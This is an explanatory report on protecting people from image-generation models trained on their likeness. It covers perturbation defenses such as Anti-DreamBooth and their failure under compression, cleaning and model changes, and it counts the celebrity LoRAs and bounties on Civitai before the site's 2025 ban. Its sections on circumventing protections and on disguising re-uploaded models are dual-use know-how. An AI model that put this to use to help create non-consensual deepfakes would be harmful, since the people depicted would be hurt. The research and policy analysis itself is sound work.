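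Other differences in the training also weakened the protection, and some removed it. One change lowered the average for MIMA, a version of IMMA for several concepts, from 21 to −5, meaning the hardened models learned the styles better than the unhardened ones. Preparing IMMA and CLAMP for particular differences in advance did not restore the protection.

Small errors are more likely to ruin a likeness than an imitation of a style, so hardening that only partly reduces a model's ability to learn might protect a person's face better than a painter's style. That possibility is a reason to test hardening on faces, but it doesn't show that hardening works.

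A more basic difficulty in protecting the schoolteacher is that the developer needs pictures of a subject to simulate training on it, and has none of the teacher. *PersGuard* (2025) has much the same limitation. It builds a hidden reaction into the model that blocks personalization on protected images but not on others, so someone presumably has to supply the protected images before release. A developer could instead try to harden a model against learning any new face. That would protect the teacher without needing a photograph, but it would also stop people from making portraits of themselves. Users could still choose an older open model that nobody has hardened.

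### Anti-DreamBooth step by step

Altering the photographs doesn't require the developer's cooperation. Le, Phung and colleagues (2023), in *Anti-DreamBooth*, add a protective perturbation $\delta^{(i)}$ to each photograph $x^{(i)}$ and publish only the sum. The problem again has two levels:

$$\delta^{*(i)}=\arg\max_{\delta^{(i)}}L\big(\theta^*,x^{(i)}\big)\quad\text{where}\quad\theta^*=\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_i L_{\mathrm{db}}\big(\theta,\,x^{(i)}+\delta^{(i)}\big),\qquad\big\|\delta^{(i)}\big\|\le\eta$$

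The simulated user trains a model on the altered photographs with the DreamBooth loss $L_{\mathrm{db}}$, which produces the weights $\theta^*$. The defender chooses the perturbations so that this model has a large denoising error $L$ on the person's unaltered photographs. The budget $\eta$, which Le and colleagues set to 0.05, limits how much any color value in any pixel may change.

They approximate the solution in rounds, using a stand-in model that plays the part of the user's. At the start of each round, the computer copies the stand-in and trains the copy on a few clean photographs of the person. It then uses the copy to adjust the perturbations, repeating the step

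$$x'\leftarrow\Pi_\eta\big(x'+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L)\big)$$

This moves every color value in the altered photograph $x'$ up or down by $\alpha=0.005$, whichever raises the copy's error. The operation $\Pi_\eta$ keeps each value within 0.05 of the original. At the end of the round, the computer trains the stand-in itself on the newly altered photographs, so that it stays close to the model a real user would have. The whole process took about five minutes on a data-center graphics card.

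Le and colleagues tested this on 50 people from VGGFace2, a collection of face photographs, using four photographs of each. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 with DreamBooth. Identity similarity fell from 0.63 with clean photographs to 0.33 with altered ones, and the share of generated pictures with no detectable face rose from 7 to 63 percent. The effect was smaller on the higher-quality portraits in CelebA-HQ, where identity similarity fell from 0.68 to 0.50.

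The score of 0.33 covers only the pictures in which software could find a face. It is well above the near-zero scores typical of unrelated people, so some resemblance probably remained. In a separate test, 40 participants looked at six generated pictures of each person. They judged that an average of 3.70 showed the right person when the model had trained on clean photographs and 1.16 when it had trained on altered ones, which may still be enough for someone who wants a single usable fake.

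A larger budget gives more protection but a worse photograph. With a budget of 0.01, identity similarity was 0.58. Raising the budget to 0.15 reduced similarity to 0.15, but a standard measure of visible distortion was more than twice as high as with a budget of 0.05.

### Stronger and faster perturbations

Newer methods do better in the same kind of test. In *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization*, Park, Kang and Ahn (2026) compared ten methods on 20 people, training LoRAs on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Identity similarity was 0.454 without protection, 0.325 with Anti-DreamBooth and 0.106 with their own method. With one of the older methods it was 0.502, higher than without protection.

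Park and colleagues trained a separate diffusion model to generate a perturbation for any photograph. They first trained it to imitate perturbations calculated the slow way, then trained it on its own output, with a reward for disrupting a simulated user. On the same graphics card, it took about one second per photograph, compared with 92 seconds for Anti-DreamBooth and 1,667 for the slowest method.

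In *Location Matters*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) present SEAL, a method that makes the alteration harder to see by changing only 5 percent of the pixels. It targets the autoencoder, which describes each number in the latent by an average and a variance. SEAL chooses the pixels that raise the variance most, which makes the encoded face too uncertain to learn from. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, identity similarity fell to 0.07, compared with 0.68 when the team changed the same number of pixels at random positions.

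These averages hide large differences between people. *Evaluating Adversarial Protections for Diffusion Personalization* (2025) compared eight methods and found that none was consistently best and that the effect varied widely from one sample to another. The teacher couldn't know in advance whether the protection would work on a particular set of photographs.

### After compression, cleaning or a change of model

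Websites routinely shrink and compress uploaded photographs, which can destroy much of a faint protective pattern. In Le and colleagues' test, JPEG compression raised identity similarity from 0.33 to between 0.49 and 0.59, depending on its strength. Unprotected photographs gave 0.63, so compression undid between 53 and 87 percent of the protection. Le and colleagues describe the defense as only slightly weaker because the generated pictures still scored poorly for quality, but the identity score matters more to a person who doesn't want to be recognized. Yang and colleagues found that compression and resizing weaken SEAL too.

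Someone can also deliberately clean the perturbations out of the photographs. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fragile by Design*, tested four face protections this way, and none remained effective, even though the perturbations were made for the same model and prompt that the simulated user then used, which favored the defense. They also found that the perturbations often leave visible stripes or patterns, which can reveal that a photograph is protected.

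Researchers have responded by including cleaning in the simulation. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) describes a perturbation designed to survive a particular kind of cleaning, and Park and colleagues optimize theirs to survive several simple kinds. This should help against routine processing by websites. It has the same weakness against deliberate cleaning that a hardened model has against deliberate attacks, because the defender has to guess what the other side will do.

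The defender must also guess which model will be used. Perturbations made for one model usually work on closely related ones. When Le and colleagues made theirs with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and trained DreamBooth on version 2.1, identity similarity was 0.31, about the same as when the versions matched. SEAL worked much less well on SDXL, where identity similarity was 0.56 instead of 0.07. A likely reason is that SDXL has its own autoencoder. Park and colleagues tested only Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 and SDXL, which all use the older U-Net design, so their results provide little evidence about transformer models such as FLUX.2.

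### How many photographs need protection

All the results so far are for cases where every photograph the user has is altered. Le and colleagues also trained models on mixtures of altered and unaltered photographs, always with four photographs in total.

| Altered photographs | Clean photographs | Identity similarity | Pictures with no detectable face |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.33 | 63% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.43 | 50% |
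| 2 | 2 | 0.53 | 29% |
| 1 | 3 | 0.61 | 8% |
| 0 | 4 | 0.63 | 7% |

The paper concludes that the defense still works when only half the photographs are altered. But when protection is measured by identity similarity, one unaltered photograph removes a third of it and two remove two thirds.

A user who can find enough clean photographs doesn't need the altered ones at all. If $k$ clean photographs are enough to train a model, a person with $n$ public photographs can leave at most $k-1$ of them clean. The share that needs protection is therefore

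$$\frac{n-k+1}{n}$$

Suppose the schoolteacher appears in 40 public photographs. If five clean ones are enough to fine-tune a model on the teacher's face, 36 of the 40 need protection, or 90 percent. If three are enough, 38 do, or 95 percent. For someone with 200 photographs, the shares rise to 98 and 99 percent. Face encoders and image editors can work from a single clean photograph, so stopping them too would require protecting every photograph with a perturbation that works against those tools as well as against fine-tuning.

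A less careful user might pick four photographs at random. If 30 of the teacher's 40 are altered, the chance that all four are altered is

$$\frac{30}{40}\times\frac{29}{39}\times\frac{28}{38}\times\frac{27}{37}\approx 0.30$$

So even if the teacher protected three quarters of the photographs, the user would get at least one clean one 70 percent of the time. To bring that down to 10 percent, the teacher would have to protect 39 of the 40.

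The teacher doesn't control all 40 photographs. Some are probably on the school's website, in a local newspaper or on friends' accounts. If 20 unaltered photographs are already public, they remain enough to train a model, however many protected ones the teacher adds later. Protection most helps people who have few public photographs so far, such as children whose parents have not posted any.

### Does a higher cost deter anyone?

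Researchers can reasonably reply that a breakable defense can still help, because many people will give up if personalization takes more effort. Zheng and Yeh say they aim to make unwanted fine-tuning harder, not impossible.

In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied how much a developer can slow training. Fine-tuning has to take smaller steps where the slope of the error changes sharply as the weights move, a property called curvature. In a standard worst-case calculation, the number of steps grows with the square of the curvature, so doubling the curvature quadruples the number of steps. The researchers found a way to raise the curvature without changing the model's output.

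But Rosati and colleagues also proved that someone with enough knowledge can undo this slowing of training, and a broad class of similar methods, using resources that grow only in proportion to the size of the model. They therefore recommend slowing to prevent accidental misuse, not to protect against determined people. They state that no known method can definitively prevent someone from training open weights for purposes such as deepfakes.

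The evidence on faces and styles also suggests that getting around these protections takes little extra work. Li and colleagues describe the changes that defeated hardening as needing few resources, and Chen and colleagues note that some ways of cleaning photographs require no knowledge of machine learning. Only the person who trains a LoRA has to do this work, not those who download it. The protections might deter a student who follows a standard tutorial and gives up after a bad result, and Le and colleagues point out that many people use the default settings. They would do much less to deter an experienced maker who takes requests from others.

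### Protecting every upload

To address the coverage problem, Le and colleagues suggest that all social networks could apply the protection, with support from lawmakers. This would cover photographs of the teacher that friends and colleagues post, even if none of them knew about it.

Speed is no longer the main obstacle. Judging by Park and colleagues' measurements, a social network that received 100 million photographs a day would need about 107,000 graphics cards running around the clock to protect them with Anti-DreamBooth. Park and colleagues' own method would need about 1,200, which a large company could afford. The network would have to add the perturbation after compressing the photographs, because compression could damage it, and users would have to accept slightly altered pictures.

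The network couldn't protect copies that people had already downloaded, or photographs on sites that did not take part. It would also have to choose the perturbation when a photograph is uploaded, while someone fine-tuning on that photograph can choose the model years later. If a new model learns easily from the altered photographs, the network can replace the versions on its own site, but not the copies that other people have saved.

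## What was hosted and requested on Civitai

The defenses in the previous section try to stop people from training a likeness model, but many users download one that somebody else has made. Until 2025, Civitai had the largest known public collection of these models. Three research teams counted what users had uploaded or requested there up to January 2025, a few months before the site banned models of real people.

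### Models, tags, Buzz and bounties

Civitai opened in November 2022. It hosts checkpoints and adapters, along with pictures users have made with them. By November 2024, it had about 3 million registered users and 12 to 13 million visitors a month, according to *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026). Uploaders choose tags for their models, such as "anime", "woman" or "Celebrity". The site also publishes each model's upload date and number of downloads, so researchers could study thousands of models without running any of them.

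Civitai has its own currency, Buzz, which cost one dollar per 1,000. Users can tip the maker of a model they like. In October 2023, they also began posting bounties, which are public requests with a Buzz reward for the best response. Users can request a finished picture or video, a LoRA, or a complete checkpoint. Ghosh and colleagues say that comparable sites have no such system.

### 34,439 models with the "Celebrity" tag

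Hawkins and colleagues collected the records of all 34,439 Civitai models with the "Celebrity" tag, which users had downloaded a total of 14.9 million times. Four fifths of the models were LoRAs. In an initial check, almost all models with this tag were meant to produce photorealistic pictures of an identifiable person, so the team counted all of them as likeness models.

The models averaged about 433 downloads each, but the hundred most popular averaged more than 14,000 and accounted for nearly a tenth of all downloads. Of those hundred, 97 depicted a woman, one a man and two mixed groups. Film and television performers were the most common subjects (46 models), followed by musicians (25), people who work in pornography (14) and internet personalities (13).

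The models came from 2,804 users. One user had uploaded 975 of them, while 1,397 users had uploaded only one each. The roughly 1,400 users who had uploaded more than one accounted for 96 percent of the models, an average of about 23 each. Banning only the most active uploader would have removed less than 3 percent of the collection, and removing nearly all of it would have required banning about 1,400 accounts.

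Tips can hardly explain this much work. Together, the "Celebrity" models had received almost 1.5 million Buzz, worth about $1,500, or roughly four cents per model. Some makers may have earned more from bounties. Others may have wanted recognition. Wagner and Cetinic (2025) point out in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* that Civitai encouraged this with a leaderboard for makers of celebrity models.

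The first "Celebrity" model appeared in the month the site opened, and users added almost 2,400 in December 2024. Uploads jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released its first FLUX model. Hawkins and colleagues think this happened because the new model made personalization easier and better. The timing fits that explanation but doesn't rule out others, such as growth in the site's membership.

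### Labeling models by hand

Hawkins and colleagues read the names and descriptions of 15,349 models on Civitai and Hugging Face. They chose models with "Flux", "Stable Diffusion" or "SD" in the name and at least 250 total downloads on Civitai or 10 downloads a month on Hugging Face. On Civitai, they included only LoRAs.

They judged that 2,081 of these models depicted a real person. (One total in the paper is 2,083, but the rows behind it add up to 2,081.) Women were the subjects of 96 percent, judging mainly by their names. Only 197 of the models were on Hugging Face. The rest were on Civitai, where the share of real people differed greatly between the two model families:

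| Civitai LoRAs in the hand-labeled set | Stable Diffusion | FLUX |
|---|---|---|
| LoRAs examined | 7,119 | 3,072 |
| LoRAs of real people | 799 (11%) | 1,085 (35%) |
| Downloads of those LoRAs | 759,049 | 721,705 |
| Share of all downloads in the set | 8.5% | 21% |

Likeness LoRAs for FLUX and Stable Diffusion had almost the same number of downloads, although FLUX had been available for about five months and Stable Diffusion for more than two years. The comparison is rough because the set leaves out LoRAs named only after the person. Makers may also have been more likely to mention a new base model in the title than an old one.

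In December 2024, real people were the subjects of 44.3 percent of new FLUX LoRAs. This figure appears to cover only LoRAs that met the same criteria, with "Flux" in the name and at least 250 downloads. A model from December had just a few weeks to reach 250 downloads, so the figure favors subjects that become popular quickly and may not hold for all the FLUX models people made.

### The reported cost of making one

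Hawkins and colleagues write that making a likeness model requires 20 photographs, 24 gigabytes of graphics memory and 15 minutes. They didn't train any models themselves. The number of photographs comes from makers' descriptions of their models and from a guide on Civitai, which suggests 20 to 30 for a FLUX LoRA. Some of the most popular models used about 200. The time and memory figures come from a YouTube video that advertised how quick the process was.

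The three figures together are an advertised minimum rather than a measurement, and someone promoting a method has a reason to quote the best case. Fifteen minutes would not cover finding and sorting the photographs or repeating a failed attempt, and among consumer graphics cards, only high-end ones have 24 gigabytes of memory. The time is still plausible because it is close to what the PhotoMaker researchers measured for DreamBooth, so a safeguard should not depend on training being slow or expensive.

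### A second count, from the site's own flag

Wagner and Cetinic studied nearly the whole site (journal version in *Big Data & Society*, 2026). Their dataset from 19 January 2025 covers 231,252 models (9,948 checkpoints and 221,304 adapters). To identify models of real people, they relied on the "person of interest" flag in Civitai's records, which was present on 33,804 adapters, or 15.27 percent.

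Wagner and Cetinic then tried to identify the people the adapters depicted. A program cleaned up each file name and extracted anything that looked like a person's name. They gave this name, with hints from the tags, to three language models. Each model had to return the person's full name, country, gender and up to three professions, or "unknown". They kept an entry only if at least two models returned the same name and country and all three returned the same gender. They then removed fictional characters and merged the entries for each person.

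This left 8,243 people. Actors were the largest group among both women and men, and adult performers were second among women. The most common countries were the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. Dividing the 33,804 flagged adapters by the number of identified people gives about four per person, but the true average is lower because some adapters depicted people whom the language models could not identify.

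The method can recognize only people with a public record. If someone had uploaded a LoRA under the schoolteacher's name, the language models would probably have answered "unknown", which would have left the teacher out of the results, or mistaken the teacher for a better-known namesake, who would have been counted instead. The number 8,243 is therefore an estimate of how many publicly known people had a model on the site, and the professions describe only them.

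### Why the first two counts nearly agree

The "Celebrity" tag was on 34,439 models and the "person of interest" flag was on 33,804, a difference of less than 2 percent. The counts are close mainly because both teams queried the same site through the same interface at almost the same time. A model of an actor would normally have both labels, so the two counts largely cover the same files. Wagner and Cetinic counted only adapters, while Hawkins and colleagues included checkpoints, which may explain part of the difference.

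Similar totals don't show that the two labels were on the same models, and neither paper reports the overlap. For example, if 30,804 models had both labels, 3,635 had only the tag and 3,000 had only the flag, the totals would match those reported, but 37,439 models would have had at least one label.

Both counts also miss any model with neither label, such as one whose maker disguised the subject. Their agreement is good evidence that Civitai's records marked about 34,000 models as depicting real people, but much weaker evidence of how many such models the site held in all.

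### Bounties for real people

Requests show what users wanted, including models that nobody had made yet. Ghosh and colleagues saved the pages of 4,847 public bounties from 15 October 2023 to 30 January 2025. Requesters had paid the reward for 84 percent of them. About three in five bounties asked for a LoRA, which the requester and others could keep using afterward.

People who post a bounty usually add example pictures, which Civitai rates on a scale from PG to XXX. Ghosh and colleagues called a bounty explicit if any of its pictures was rated R or higher. They used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, to look for requests involving real people. They gave it the title, description and pictures of the milder bounties, but only the text of the explicit ones, because such models won't process very explicit images. One researcher checked all 346 suspected cases by hand and rejected 23.

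That left 323 requests for real people, about 7 percent of all bounties. About 290 of them targeted women. Of the 323, 299 were in the milder group and 24 in the explicit group. The search probably missed few milder requests, since GPT-4.1 agreed with a human annotator on all 12 real-person cases in a test sample. It could more easily have missed explicit requests, because a picture might have been the only clue to who the target was.

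The figure of 24 also understates the demand for sexual images because the division depends on the example pictures. A bounty with a clothed portrait and a description inviting nudity would be in the milder group.

Civitai displays a notice on some bounties that ask for a real person's likeness. Ghosh and colleagues found it on 85.6 percent of the milder requests and 58.3 percent of the explicit ones. It was missing from 43 milder requests and 10 of the 24 explicit ones. With so few explicit requests, one more notice would have raised their share by about four points, but one or two cases can't explain a gap of 27 points. Civitai already prohibited sexual depictions of real people, so the requests that most clearly broke its rules were the least likely to carry the notice.

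To measure whether a few people posted most of the requests, Ghosh and colleagues used the Gini coefficient:

$$G=\frac{1}{nT}\sum_{i<j}|x_i-x_j|$$

Here $n$ is the number of requesters, $x_i$ is the number of bounties that requester $i$ posted, and $T$ is the total number of bounties. The sum covers every pair of requesters once. The coefficient is 0 if everyone posted the same number and approaches 1 if one person in a large group posted them all. Suppose four people posted one bounty each and a fifth posted six. The fifth person's count differs from each of the others by five, so the differences add up to 20, and $G$ is 20 / (5 × 10) = 0.4.

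Requests for real people were only slightly more concentrated than the rest of the marketplace, with a coefficient of 0.45, compared with 0.41 for all milder bounties and 0.37 for all explicit ones. The most active fifth of requesters posted about 56 percent of the requests for real people. The makers were at least as concentrated, with a coefficient of 0.47 or more when the same formula is applied to the upload figures of Hawkins and colleagues. Watching the most active accounts would therefore help a host on both sides of the market, but it would miss many people who posted only once.

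The paper does not support the widely repeated claim that 86 percent of requests for deepfakes on Civitai involved LoRAs. Biometric Update's *AI platforms flippant about stopping deepfake porn; authorities stepping in* attributes that figure to the researchers, but the paper gives the share of LoRAs only for bounties of all kinds, about three in five. Its closest number is the 85.6 percent of milder real-person requests that displayed the notice. The article's writer may have confused the two, or the researchers may have supplied a figure that is not in the paper. The data are public, so someone could check the claim by recounting.

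### Pictures, intentions and private files

Download counts don't show how many images people made or how many people made them. A user might download a file three times and never open it, or download it once and generate thousands of images. Hawkins and colleagues did not run the models, for ethical reasons, so they could not test how sexual or convincing the images were.

The pictures on Civitai don't fill this gap, because people who made sexual images of real individuals had good reason not to post them on a site that prohibited them. Wagner and Cetinic collected the records of more than 40 million pictures and found that the share rated "not safe for work" rose from 41 percent in January 2023 to 80 percent in December 2024, but these figures cover only what users were willing to post.

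Tags are also weak evidence of what makers intended. Of the "Celebrity" models, 14.5 percent had the tag "sexy", but only 0.2 percent had "nude" and 0.1 percent had "nsfw". The rules may have led makers to choose milder words. Another 2,975 models had a tag that identified the subject as a pornographic performer. Such a tag describes the person's occupation and only suggests how the maker expected others to use the file. Searching the descriptions can also mislead, because some makers mention pornography to ask users not to make it.

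The captions used in training have the same problem. Wagner and Cetinic examined the 40,000 most popular models and found that 42.6 percent of those of real people had captions with terms from Danbooru, an anime site whose vocabulary includes many sexual words. Common training programs can add these terms automatically, so a sexual caption may reflect the maker's choice of software rather than their purpose.

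Hawkins and colleagues found no mention of consent in any of the model descriptions they examined. Some subjects may have agreed without the maker saying so, but it seems very unlikely that the user with 975 uploads asked every subject.

None of the three studies could include files that people kept to themselves or shared elsewhere. In *It Takes a Forum*, Butler (2026) analyzed about 360,000 posts and comments on two large internet forums between June and November 2025, after Civitai's ban. On one forum, users shared 156 LoRAs that targeted 141 female celebrities. The other contained links to 54 commercial services for undressing people in photographs. The 156 LoRAs are far fewer than Civitai's 34,000, but the count covers only one forum over 165 days and excludes closed groups.

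### People who are not famous

The name of the "Celebrity" tag is misleading, because some of the people depicted by models with the tag were not well known. Among these models, 1,165 also had a tag for Instagram, 504 for YouTube, 317 for Twitch and 287 for TikTok. Together these make up less than 7 percent of the total, even if no model had two of the platform tags. Some of their subjects were certainly well known, but Hawkins and colleagues found a model of one person with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

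The clearest case of a private person being targeted comes from bounties. Soon after the feature appeared in 2023, 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* reported at least one request for a model of someone with no significant presence online. An influencer targeted by another bounty told 404 Media that she had dealt with misuse of her pictures for years, but had never imagined this and didn't know what she could do about it.

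Ghosh and colleagues describe three requesters who said they wanted a model of themselves. A fourth said the woman in the pictures was his wife, but only after other users had publicly questioned the ethics of his request. All four may have been telling the truth, but neither Civitai nor the people competing for the reward could check. A spouse who didn't know about the bounty also could not have objected to it.

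These scattered cases can't show how common models of private people were. Hawkins and colleagues searched for a tag that means "famous", and Wagner and Cetinic could identify only people whom language models recognized, so both methods tend to miss someone like the schoolteacher. Uploaders also had little reason to publish a model of the teacher, because hardly anyone else would want to download it. Still, the requests that AI Forensics recorded show that demand for pictures of unknown people exists.

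Someone who can't train a LoRA of the teacher at home and posts a bounty instead has to describe the target and usually supply photographs. Civitai could therefore see the request before anyone had made the model, whereas someone who trains the LoRA at home never has to tell a host about it.

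## Civitai's rules on real people and the removal of 2025

For its first two and a half years, Civitai let users publish likeness models and restricted only some of the pictures made with them. It tightened its rules in steps from August 2024 and banned the models in May 2025.

| Period | Likeness models | Bounties for real people | Pictures of real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before August 2024 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed unless sexual |
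| August 2024 to spring 2025 | Allowed | Banned | Allowed unless sexual |
| Spring 2025 to 22 May 2025 | Allowed, but harder to find and no longer a source of income | Banned | Allowed unless sexual, with the same limits |
| Since 22 May 2025 | Banned | Banned | Banned |

### The early rule and its gap

*Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* (Maiberg, 2025), an article on the news site 404 Media, describes Civitai's early policy. Users could upload models of real people and models of particular sexual acts and fetishes. Civitai forbade only combining the two to make sexual pictures of real people without their consent.

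Civitai could enforce that rule only on pictures generated or posted on the site. Someone who downloaded one file of each kind could combine them at home or on a rented cloud server, then post the results on a pornography site, Telegram or social media. Maiberg followed online communities that make such pictures and repeatedly saw members explain how easy this was and link to the files on Civitai. Most of the models depicted film stars and minor internet celebrities, but some depicted private people.

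The forbidden images appeared only on computers and websites that Civitai did not run, so the rule did more to keep them off Civitai's own site than to protect the people they showed.

Enforcement was difficult even on those pages. In *Facial Recognition*, a post on Civitai's feedback board, a user complained that others often posted sexual pictures made with likeness models. The user said that spotting these pictures took a mix of face recognition and human intuition, which worked for very famous people. But moderators could reportedly miss someone little known in English-speaking countries, or dismiss a report because they did not recognize the face. This is one user's impression, but the problem would be worse for the schoolteacher, whose face no moderator would know.

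Civitai had more control over its own image generator. 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* reports that on the day the outlet published an investigation of the site, Civitai began blocking prompts that combined a celebrity's name with sexual terms. The filter did not affect downloaded files.

Users also protested when Civitai's generator stopped making any adult pictures. Civitai soon announced on its site that it had a potential new "inference partner", a company whose computers run the models, and that adult pictures might return the next day. Civitai apparently looked for another supplier when the existing one became an obstacle, as it later did with payment companies.

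According to Ghosh and colleagues, Civitai displayed a notice on some bounties that permitted only non-sexual pictures and non-commercial use, and gave the person depicted or a legal representative a way to request removal. This helped only people who knew about the bounty. The teacher would have had to search a site for AI models to find it, and the page might not have carried the notice.

### The ban on requests in August 2024

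Ghosh and colleagues established from Civitai's terms of service that the site banned bounties for depictions of real people sometime between 17 and 22 August 2024. They found that such bounties persisted after the ban. They could not observe Civitai's internal moderation, so they don't know how many requests it refused or deleted.

The ban applied only to requests, so a user could no longer offer a reward for a LoRA of an actor, but anyone who made one without being asked could still publish it. Uploads of "Celebrity" models continued to grow, reaching almost 2,400 in December. The ban probably changed little for famous people, whose fans would make models anyway. It mattered more for private people, because a maker has little reason to train a model of a stranger unless somebody asks for it.

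### Pressure from payment companies

Civitai (2025) wrote in an October announcement that payment processors, the companies that handle card payments for websites, had told it in January to remove all adult content or lose the ability to take payments. It said that better moderation or less adult content would not have been enough.

That spring, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*, Civitai banned depictions of incest, self-harm, several fetishes, hypnosis and guns pointed at people. As a compromise, it still allowed content showing real people, but made it harder to find and stopped users from earning money with it. Losing this income probably discouraged few makers, since tips had brought in only about four cents per "Celebrity" model.

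The compromise failed. On 20 May, Civitai told users in *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) that they would soon be unable to buy Buzz or memberships by card. It explained that some payment companies consider generative AI sites high-risk, especially if users can post adult content, even when that content is legal and moderated. The processor left on 22 May, a day early and without warning. Users spend Buzz to generate pictures, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*, so the loss affected the site's main paid service.

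Some users asked why Civitai didn't restore the old rules if the new ones had not saved its card payments. Civitai answered that it needed the new rules even to begin talks with specialist processors, and that reversing them would end those talks immediately.

### The notice of 22 May 2025

Civitai announced the ban in its *Policy Update* (2025), on the day its payment processor left. The ban covered every model and picture based on a real person, whether a celebrity or a private individual, even if it was harmless. This included fan art of a film character with the actor's face. Uploaders would keep access to their files for a short time before Civitai removed them.

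Civitai described the ban as "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and wrote that it had to finish the work that week. It also cited "an increasingly strict regulatory landscape", naming the Take It Down Act, a US law against non-consensual intimate imagery that the president had signed that week, and the European Union's AI Act.

The demands of payment companies explain the timing and scope of the ban better than these laws do. The deadline came from the talks with payment partners. Civitai also removed clothed portraits, although the Take It Down Act concerns intimate imagery. Two months later, *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, an investigation by Transformer, a publication that covers AI, noted that neither the United States nor the United Kingdom had explicitly banned distributing tools for making such imagery. In its October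 review of the year, Civitai blamed the payment processors and mentioned neither law.

New laws may still have contributed by making payment companies more cautious. Civitai did not name the companies or publish their terms, so outsiders can't tell whether the companies insisted on removing every portrait or Civitai chose a broad rule because it was simpler to apply.

Civitai described the January ultimatum as being about adult content in general. It might have satisfied the ultimatum by removing all pornography and keeping clothed likenesses, but it kept most of the pornography and removed the likenesses. Adult content was apparently more important to its business. This was the better choice for the people depicted, because users could have combined the likenesses with pornographic checkpoints from other sites.

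### The case for the ban and the objections

Maiberg, who had covered the site since 2023, expected the ban to hamper NCII production considerably, at least for a while. In a Telegram channel devoted to these images, users urged each other to save as many models as possible, then complained that many were already gone. One prolific maker admitted that the removal was a real setback.

The history of the narrower rule also supports a broad one. A host can't tell from a LoRA of a clothed actor how someone who downloads it will use it. Civitai had tried to allow the file but forbid the harmful use, which then moved elsewhere. Consent would have been a better criterion, but Hawkins and colleagues found no mention of it in the descriptions they read.

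The ban also removed lawful work. Civitai acknowledged that the ban would frustrate many users, and it made no exception for people who had published models of their own faces. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* gives the example of two deleted models of a head of state, which critics could have used for mockery. The report also says that the vast majority of the deleted models depicted female celebrities.

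Nobody has counted how many of the deleted models had an innocent purpose. Ghosh and colleagues found 323 bounties for real people, and in three of them, about 1 percent, the requester said they wanted a model of themselves. The share among uploaded models could be different. People who want self-portraits also have less need for a hosting site, because they can train a LoRA and keep it on their own computer. Satirists lost more from the removal, because a shared model saved each of them from having to train their own.

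In the notice, Civitai said it was working with other companies on ways to verify consent, which might allow it to readmit some likeness models. That would address the objection about self-portraits but not the one about satire, because politicians rarely consent to being ridiculed. Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026), a collection of the site's weekly updates from August to November 2026, lists no system for verifying consent.

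Other critics objected that payment companies had made the decision. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* describes these companies as the "ultimate arbiter" of what people can easily find online. Civitai complained that risk departments were holding creativity hostage. Civitai had a financial interest, but the complaint has some merit. Users could not read the payment companies' terms or appeal to them. A payment company also has reason to protect itself first. The January demand did not mention real people's faces, but it would have removed adult pictures of invented characters.

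Civitai had hosted models of real people through two years of critical reporting, and no law had made it stop. Journalists, researchers and the people depicted had failed to get the models removed, but payment companies succeeded within a few months. This kind of pressure works only on a host that needs card payments, and only while the payment companies care about the issue. The ban left the people depicted on Civitai better off, but pressure from payment companies is a poor substitute for a law that protects the person depicted.

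### Saving the files

Tensor.Art, a competing site for sharing models and generating pictures, also restricted pornographic content and depictions of celebrities. According to 404 Media, the site said the restriction was temporary and attributed it to payment processors. Makers of likeness models had then lost two of the most convenient places to publish them.

Earlier in May, when Civitai first disclosed the pressure from its payment processor, a group on the chat service Discord began to archive the site's models. It had more than 100 members by 27 May. Maiberg reports that Civitai blocked access to many models sooner than the group had expected, and one member wrote that thousands could no longer be backed up. By acting quickly instead of announcing a date weeks in advance, Civitai gave the archivists less time and probably prevented models of some people from being copied.

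By July, users had uploaded more than 5,000 of the removed models to Hugging Face. 404 Media identified them using a list of deleted models from Wagner and Cetinic, who told the publication that Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 models of real people.

That is far more than the roughly 34,000 that researchers counted in January. If users had kept adding models at December's rate of about 2,400 a month, the total would have reached nearly 44,000 after four more months. The remaining 6,000 or so may have had neither the "Celebrity" tag nor the "person of interest" flag, so both counts would have missed them. Uploads may also have accelerated.

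The 5,000 copies are at most a tenth of the deleted models. But 404 Media looked for copies on only one site, two months after the ban, while the group was still uploading. The most popular models were also the most likely to survive, because more people already had them. If the archivists saved those first, the copies could account for much more than a tenth of the deleted models' use.

The copies were harder to find than the originals. Uploaders gave them meaningless names, so a search for a celebrity on Hugging Face would not have found them. People had to know about a separate index that the archivists maintained. On Civitai, someone could have come across a likeness model just by browsing.

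### What Hugging Face forbids and what it removes

Hugging Face bans unlawful, defamatory and intentionally deceptive content, as well as sexual content used for harassment or created without explicit consent. 404 Media points out that this policy doesn't explicitly forbid likeness models. The company's ethics team lists respect for consent among its principles, but that principle is not an upload rule.

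This leaves much the same gap as Civitai's early policy. A LoRA that its maker labels as pornographic clearly conflicts with the rule on consent, but one with a neutral name and no sample pictures doesn't, although people can misuse it just as easily. Hiding the names therefore made the archivists' files harder for moderators to find and any violation harder to prove.

Transformer looked for files that did break the rule and found dozens of models explicitly designed to generate pornographic pictures of female celebrities. It also found one intended for sexual pictures of an actress with a teenage appearance, which had been on the site for almost five months. A Hugging Face spokesperson said that its team was always working to identify violations and asked people to report any they knew of. After Transformer sent a list of links, the company removed some but not all of the models, and did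 not ban the accounts that had uploaded many of them.

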